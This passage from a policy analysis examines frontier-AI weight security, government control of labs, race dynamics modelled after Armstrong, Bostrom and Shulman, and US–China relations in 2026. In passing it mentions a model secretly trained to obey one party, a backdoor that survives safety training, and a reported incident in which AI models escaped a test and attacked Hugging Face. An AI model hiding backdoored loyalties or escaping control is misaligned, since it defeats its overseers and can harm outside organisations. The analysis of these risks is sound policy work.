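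But governments lose secrets too. In 2017, an NSA hacking tool that had leaked online helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals. A single project would also give spies one obvious target, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice if its security was poor or its model behaved dangerously.

Safety advocates want outside testing and published risk reports partly because they fear that a few officials or executives could gain unchecked power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If AI could do most of their work, whoever controlled it would need much less cooperation. Someone could also train a model to secretly obey them. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior in the experiment described earlier. If only a handful of cleared people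 can examine the model, they are less likely to find such behavior, and some of them may have put it there.

A hawk can reply that under private control, executives would hold this power and voters couldn't remove them, and that the result would be worse if Beijing stole the model. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason for the government to keep its own conduct secret. Inspectors with security clearances could report to Congress instead of to the agency that directs the work, and major changes to a model could require approval from both the company and an outside body. These checks would add a few people who might leak, but that risk seems worth accepting when the alternative is to trust whoever is in charge.

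Others in both camps oppose state control because it would slow the labs or drive allies away. Clearance rules could force out foreign researchers, as Brundage feared, and officials could take weeks to approve an experiment that a company would run the same afternoon. Supporters of control can reply that theft would erase a lead faster than these delays would. That holds only if the government's security is much better than the company's, and only for models valuable enough that a state would try to steal them.

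Allies have already reacted to the June order. President Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. RUSI links such fears to a push for independence. The European Commission has announced measures on "technological sovereignty", and a group of companies that includes the arms maker BAE Systems plans to design Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. RUSI also expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, the most popular of which are Chinese.

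The same thing happened with nuclear weapons after the 1946 Act cut off Britain, which had helped build the atomic bomb. Britain tested its own in 1952. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite satellite navigation. Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis.

Losing allies would hurt China hawks' goals by sending customers to Chinese models, and safety advocates' goals by leaving more developers with dangerous weights to guard. Supporters of state control can answer that Washington could promise allies access, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, and that the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958. However, Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, so a promise would probably reduce, but not end, demand for independent models.

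### What to check in a proposal

Both camps can get most of what they want without a state-run project. Shared intelligence, a mandatory security standard and evaluators inside the labs would help keep weights from thieves of any nationality. It makes more sense to classify weights, attack methods and the details of a site's defenses than all of a company's research.

A policymaker should first check who would get access to the models. A proposal should name the agencies and specify whether they may use a model in their operations or only test it, because an intelligence service with early access to a model that can hack would have reason to use it for its own hacking. It should also specify whether independent researchers and allied bodies, such as Britain's AISI, can test the model. Access should begin when employees start using a model internally, rather than shortly before its release.

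To appeal an order, a company needs written reasons, though parts may be secret, and a hearing before someone who didn't issue the order. An emergency order could expire after 14 days unless an independent panel whose members have security clearances confirmed it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under that rule the government would have had to justify them to the panel. Customers and foreign employees also need a way to be heard, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not argue their case.

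Finally, a proposal should specify what stays public. The public could see which dangers the government tests for, what standard it applies, how many models it has delayed and for how long, and a summary of the risks. If a company or an agency blacks out part of a report, an independent reader with a security clearance should confirm that the missing text would help an attacker, not just embarrass the company or agency.

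### Telling when control has gone too far

Officials can check whether a restriction goes too far by testing the best downloadable models on the task that worries them. If those models do it equally well, restricting one American company achieves almost nothing. Anthropic ran such a comparison after the June order. The government should run one before issuing an order, or within days afterward if an emergency leaves no time.

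The record of refusals shows whether voluntary access is voluntary in practice. If no developer declines, or if those that do soon lose contracts or receive export orders, the government has created a licensing system without the usual safeguards. An annual count of requests, refusals and delayed models would show whether this is happening without exposing any model's secrets. So far the public has only reports from unnamed officials and company insiders.

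Another warning sign is a restriction that outlasts its purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. Other organizations will take longer, but once they have moved too, officials would need a new reason to keep limiting research on the old methods. It would also be a warning sign if the government's demands spread from hacking or weapons to what a model may say about politics. Those rules would protect the government from criticism rather than provide the security that safety advocates and China hawks had asked for.

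## Judging whether weight security eases or worsens the US–China race

Allies objected to the June order on Anthropic's models because Washington had shown it could cut them off. China, as a rival, has to ask what the United States plans to do with models it guards so closely. Depending partly on the answer, weight security could lower or raise race pressure, the incentive to cut precautions because a rival is close behind or ahead.

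### A lead spent on caution

Weight security protects a leading developer's lead, which makes it easier for the developer to take time for safety testing. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. It can spend three months testing a new model and fixing the problems it finds, and still release the model first. But if China can copy the weights on the day training ends, it can use the model while the developer is still testing it, which gives the developer a strong reason to skip the tests.

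Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if strong chip controls and very strong protection of weights preserved the American lead, Washington could regulate frontier AI at home without fearing that someone else would build it first, "at least in the short term".

The argument works only if whoever holds the lead uses it to proceed more cautiously. Safety advocates want to use it that way, while China hawks may want to keep all of it or extend it. Both could support the same security measures and then disagree about how to use the time those measures saved.

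It also assumes that China is the rival the leader worries about. A company six months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and keeping Chinese spies out does nothing to ease that competition. A rule that makes every American frontier developer wait, like the one Dario Amodei has proposed, would do more.

### How a lock can look like a threat

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress is fairly reassuring to a rival because it can't move. Weight security looks defensive too, but the model it protects may be very good at breaking into Chinese networks, and Beijing can't see from outside whether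 the owner is testing that model or preparing to use it.

The way American officials explain weight security can worsen the race. If they say that guarded data centers will help the United States win, Chinese leaders may conclude that losing would be intolerable and cut their own precautions to catch up. Secrecy adds to the problem because a government that can't see its rival's progress tends to plan for the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. Racing would also make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

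Sharing security methods could reassure a rival. In 1962 an American official publicly described the electronic locks the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States could likewise publish methods for protecting model weights from theft by criminals and insiders. Safety advocates would welcome better security at Chinese developers, but China hawks might object that it would make American spying harder.

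### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that helps to compare the two arguments. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

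A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that team. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth almost s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Racing pays for the second team only if

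s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e without tempting its rival to race. Its safety level is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.2 to the second team, more than the 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 it would get by letting the leader win. At 0.5, the two options are worth the same, so the second team gains nothing by racing.

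This calculation uses the second team's enmity toward the leader, so for weight security, China's view of an American victory matters more than America's view of a Chinese one. A credible promise to share the benefits with China could make the leader safer even if nothing else changed.

The derivation holds, but Δ/e is only the highest of several stable safety levels. Suppose the second team has dropped all its precautions. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead, to stay in front. The second team has no reason to change course, because it loses whatever safety level it chooses. Any level between Δ and Δ/e is stable in this way. Armstrong and colleagues report the top of the range, which assumes that the teams settle on the safest stable outcome.

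### Theft against hostility

At an enmity of 0.8, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.125 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 87.5 percent. This supports the argument that weight security eases the race. The result doesn't depend much on which stable outcome the teams reach, because the whole range of safety levels falls as the lead shrinks.

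The model represents hostility as enmity, e. At a lead of 0.4, any safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 is stable when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.4 is stable when enmity is 1. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 can therefore halve safety. This supports the argument that weight security worsens the race, though less firmly, because lower hostility makes a safer race possible without guaranteeing it.

Strong security may both make theft less likely and make the rival more hostile. Suppose enmity starts at 0.8, a theft would cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, and strong security lowers the chance of theft to 10 percent. The table gives the leader's average safety level with and without strong security.

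| Chance of theft without strong security | Average safety without it | With it, if enmity stays at 0.8 | With it, if enmity rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 35 percent | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 50 percent | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 80 percent | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Security helps in every row if it leaves China no more hostile. If it raises enmity to the maximum, it helps only when theft was already more than about 35 percent likely. These inputs are invented, but security reviews have put the leading companies at or just below SL3, so a determined Chinese operation would probably succeed. That favors the easing argument for the most valuable models. For a model that Beijing has little interest in stealing, even a small increase in hostility could outweigh the benefit of security.

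The same formula covers domestic rivals if the leader has a separate lead and enmity for each rival, a slight extension of the original paper. The leader's safety level is then limited to the smallest value of Δ/e among its rivals. A lead of 0.4 over China at an enmity of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.5. If an American competitor is only 0.1 behind at an enmity of 0.4, that rivalry limits it to 0.25, and better protection against China won't raise that level until the American companies stop racing each other.

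### What secrecy does in the race model

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.8. Capability varies randomly between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is 1, dropping all precautions can make up for any shortfall in capability. When the maximum is 2, capability matters more.

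| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, maximum of 1 | Chance of disaster, maximum of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38 percent | 0 percent |
| Only their own | 63 percent | 27 percent |
| Everyone's | 59 percent | 35 percent |

A developer usually knows roughly how good its own models are, so secrecy between countries moves the race from the table's last row to its middle row. That makes the race slightly more dangerous in the first column and safer in the second, so a policymaker can't assume that hiding progress always worsens a race. But a footnote in the paper adds that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect the formulas leave out.

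Weight security also doesn't require much secrecy about progress, and the effects in the table come from hiding capabilities. A company can keep its weights in a sealed building and still let Britain's AISI publish what the model can do.

### Where the race model falls short

The modeled race happens only once, while a real race lasts for years and involves many AI models. Nobody in the modeled race can see a rival's precautions and respond, break a promise, or steal an AI model partway through, so the effect of theft has to be represented by assuming a smaller lead. The units also don't correspond to months, so a lead of 0.4 can't represent the American lead on any benchmark.

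*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, points out that a disaster is worth 0 to every team, so it hits all of them equally. That assumption fits an AI that escapes everyone's control, but not a failed system that shuts down one country's power grid, which a rival country might not mind. The model also leaves out criminals and terrorists, so it omits the danger most relevant to the nonproliferation goal.

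The leader in the model also does what a safety advocate would want, using its whole lead for precautions and finishing barely ahead. A real company might instead use the time to win customers, and a government might use it to gain a military advantage. A hawk who wants to finish as far ahead as possible would choose a safety level below Δ/e, and then a longer lead would not necessarily make anyone safer.

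### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe how states could restrain an AI race without trusting each other. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. Because each state knows its rivals can do this, none tries to build such an AI.

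Deterrence of this kind requires that rivals can see a dangerous project and stop it. SL5 would interfere with both, because a sealed network would keep out foreign agents who might slow down training and spies who report on the project's progress. A rival that could no longer see inside might assume that the attempt at dominance had already begun.

The months before the protection is ready could be the most dangerous. If Beijing thought it had a 60 percent chance of disrupting an American project now but only a 10 percent chance after the project moved to a sealed site, it would have a reason to act before the move. If the developer needed six months to switch on SL5, Beijing would have that long to consider acting.

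Protection against theft and protection against sabotage overlap only partly, so a government could choose the draft SL5 standard's smaller set of building rules. These would help keep weights from criminals and spies while leaving the site fairly easy to disrupt. However, a foreign state that can disrupt the site may also be able to plant a hidden flaw in the model, which neither safety advocates nor hawks would accept.

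Even a data center hardened to SL5 would still need power lines, cooling and a steady supply of chips, and it would remain vulnerable to missiles. SL5 would therefore rule out covert sabotage but not violent attacks. Deterrence might survive, but a rival without milder options would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Weak security is also a poor basis for deterrence. A spy with enough access to damage a model may be able to copy it, and a state that wants to catch up would rather have the model than destroy it. Threats of sabotage are of doubtful value anyway, because a training run meant to produce a weapon can look like any other, nobody has agreed which runs would justify sabotage, and the victim could retaliate. If the threats aren't credible, securing the labs does little to weaken deterrence.

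On balance, the proposal supports being open about what secured sites are for, but it does little to justify leaving weights exposed. If the United States and China told each other when a very large training run was about to start and let some outsiders test the resulting model, each could learn more about the other's work while copying less of it.

### What China did in 2026

China tightened control over its own AI in 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the state planning agency ordered Meta in April to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China. In early June, the authorities issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

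Over the following month, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open-weight. One person familiar with the talks said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law. Legal experts at a roundtable in May had proposed three tiers for open-source AI: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on publication or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive models.

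In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that threatened the country's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China and didn't mention China's own hacking.

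That month, China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the American distillation accusations and said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry" (Associated Press, 2026). Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

China published the formal rules in draft on October 16. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the additions to China's export control list. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI, according to China's Ministry of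 Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

The draft is much milder than the July talks suggested it might be. Companies that want to publish AI technology openly would get a license almost automatically, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television, which said AI companies could continue business "as usual".

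### The Trump–Xi talks

Meanwhile, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States.

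When Xi visited Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American announcement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "AI", so the name doesn't mean they cover only systems smarter than people. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

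The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

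None of these commitments limits what either country may build. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American model escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Reaction, or motives China had anyway

| Chinese step | Link to American conduct | Older or separate motive |
|---|---|---|
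| Talks on restricting top models, June and July | Two of Reuters' sources described deep worry about Mythos | Keeping valuable technology and startups in China |
| Chen's warning, September | Names two American models and criticizes export controls | Fear of political unrest, first on Chen's list of AI risks |
| Threat of countermeasures, September | A direct answer to American threats against Chinese models | Little |
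| Draft export controls, October | The ministry cites other major economies' controls | Regular revisions of the list since 2001 |

China's security officials were worried about AI well before Mythos. *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (Global Times, 2025) describes a July 2025 warning about disinformation and data theft. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official habit of demanding both development and security to a 2014 declaration by Xi. When Xi praised open-source AI in a July 2026 speech, his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable.

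Chinese officials also have reasons to fear proliferation. The Commerce Ministry says that tools for generating malicious code could endanger China and everyone else if "non-state actors" got them, a concern that safety advocates in Washington share. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might, like the United States, decide that the strongest models are too dangerous to release. The ministry says the new controls aren't aimed at any particular country. Governments usually say that, but the near-automatic licenses make it more believable here than it would be for an embargo.

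The parts that do look like reactions mostly respond to American models' capabilities and to American threats. Reuters' sources said Chinese officials feared that Washington might use Mythos against China, which is an example of the security dilemma. But that fear is about the model itself, so weaker security around its weights would do little to reassure Beijing unless China expected to steal it. Chen's complaint about "closed-source ecosystems" comes closest to an objection to guarded weights, and it concerns access to technology more than security.

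The events of 2026 give little direct support to the argument that weight security worsens the race. They don't refute it either, because American companies haven't yet built anything like SL5's sealed data centers for Beijing to react to. Beijing could react much more strongly if the US government took over the labs and announced that it was doing so to beat China. Other disputes would also make it hard to tell whether weight security had caused a reaction. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the relationship just after the Shenzhen meeting.

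### Why agreements need secure weights

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous AI, they would need secure weights to make the limits work. Suppose both promised to run a certain model only in monitored data centers. One stolen copy running elsewhere would defeat the agreement, even if both governments kept their word. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data center, then monitoring that data center closely.

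Security also makes inspections easier to accept, because neither country will let foreign inspectors near its best model if they might leave with the weights or the training methods. One solution is a protected area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, without revealing the data to either. Another is a data center that both sides trust, where inspectors rerun a sample of the work a company says it has done.

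Verifying a limit on training would work like an audit of chip use. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. A site with 50,000 of these chips has 438 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors can account for 90 percent of them, the remaining 44 million are too few for a secret run of that size, but if they can account for only 80 percent, the remaining 88 million are enough. Two such sites checked to 90 percent would also leave 88 million chip-hours unaccounted for, so inspectors have to consider a country's sites together. Better training methods would also make a smaller remainder dangerous.

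Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Most other verification methods weren't ready in 2024 and needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart thought that one tamper-resistant device for monitoring what a chip does could take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips. They doubted that the protected areas in current chips would withstand attacks by the most capable states. SL5 has the same problem, so better chip security would help whether the two countries reach an agreement or keep racing.

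The two goals can still lead to different designs. If a hawk builds a site that no foreigner may ever enter, a safety advocate who later wants an agreement with Beijing may have to rebuild it. An inspection room, separate monitoring equipment and a way to prove which model is running would cost much less if they were included from the start. Including them wouldn't commit the United States to using them, just as preparing SL5 doesn't commit it to switching SL5 on.

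### Telling easing from worsening

The first sign to watch is how American developers use the time that weight security gives them. For each major model, officials could record how many weeks pass between the end of training and first use in research, how many of those weeks go to safety tests, and how far behind the best Chinese model is. If security improves and the lead holds but the tests get shorter, weight security is protecting the lead without easing the race. If tests get longer for models on sale but not for those used internally, most of the danger remains.

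China's reaction is harder to judge, because almost any Chinese measure can look like a response to an American one. Before a large step such as moving a lab into a sealed site, American officials could write down what China already seems likely to do and what would count as a hostile response. Dropping safety reviews before release, putting private labs under military control or walking out of the AI talks would be signs of hostility. Another round of Chinese export controls with easily obtained licenses would be much weaker evidence, since China was already moving in that direction.

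If intruders at a secured lab stop trying to copy files and start trying to damage training runs or cut the power, China may have shifted from trying to catch up to trying to hold the United States back. Officials should then explain what the lab is for and offer some form of inspection, while still fixing the weaknesses the intruders found.

The incident channel gives the two governments an easy way to test trust. They could send practice messages, time the replies, and see whether either side reports an accident that embarrasses it. Meetings alone are weak evidence of trust, because both leaders like to announce them. If an American lab has a serious accident and Beijing learns about it from the news, the channel has failed, and Beijing could see the next unexplained attack on a Chinese network as deliberate.
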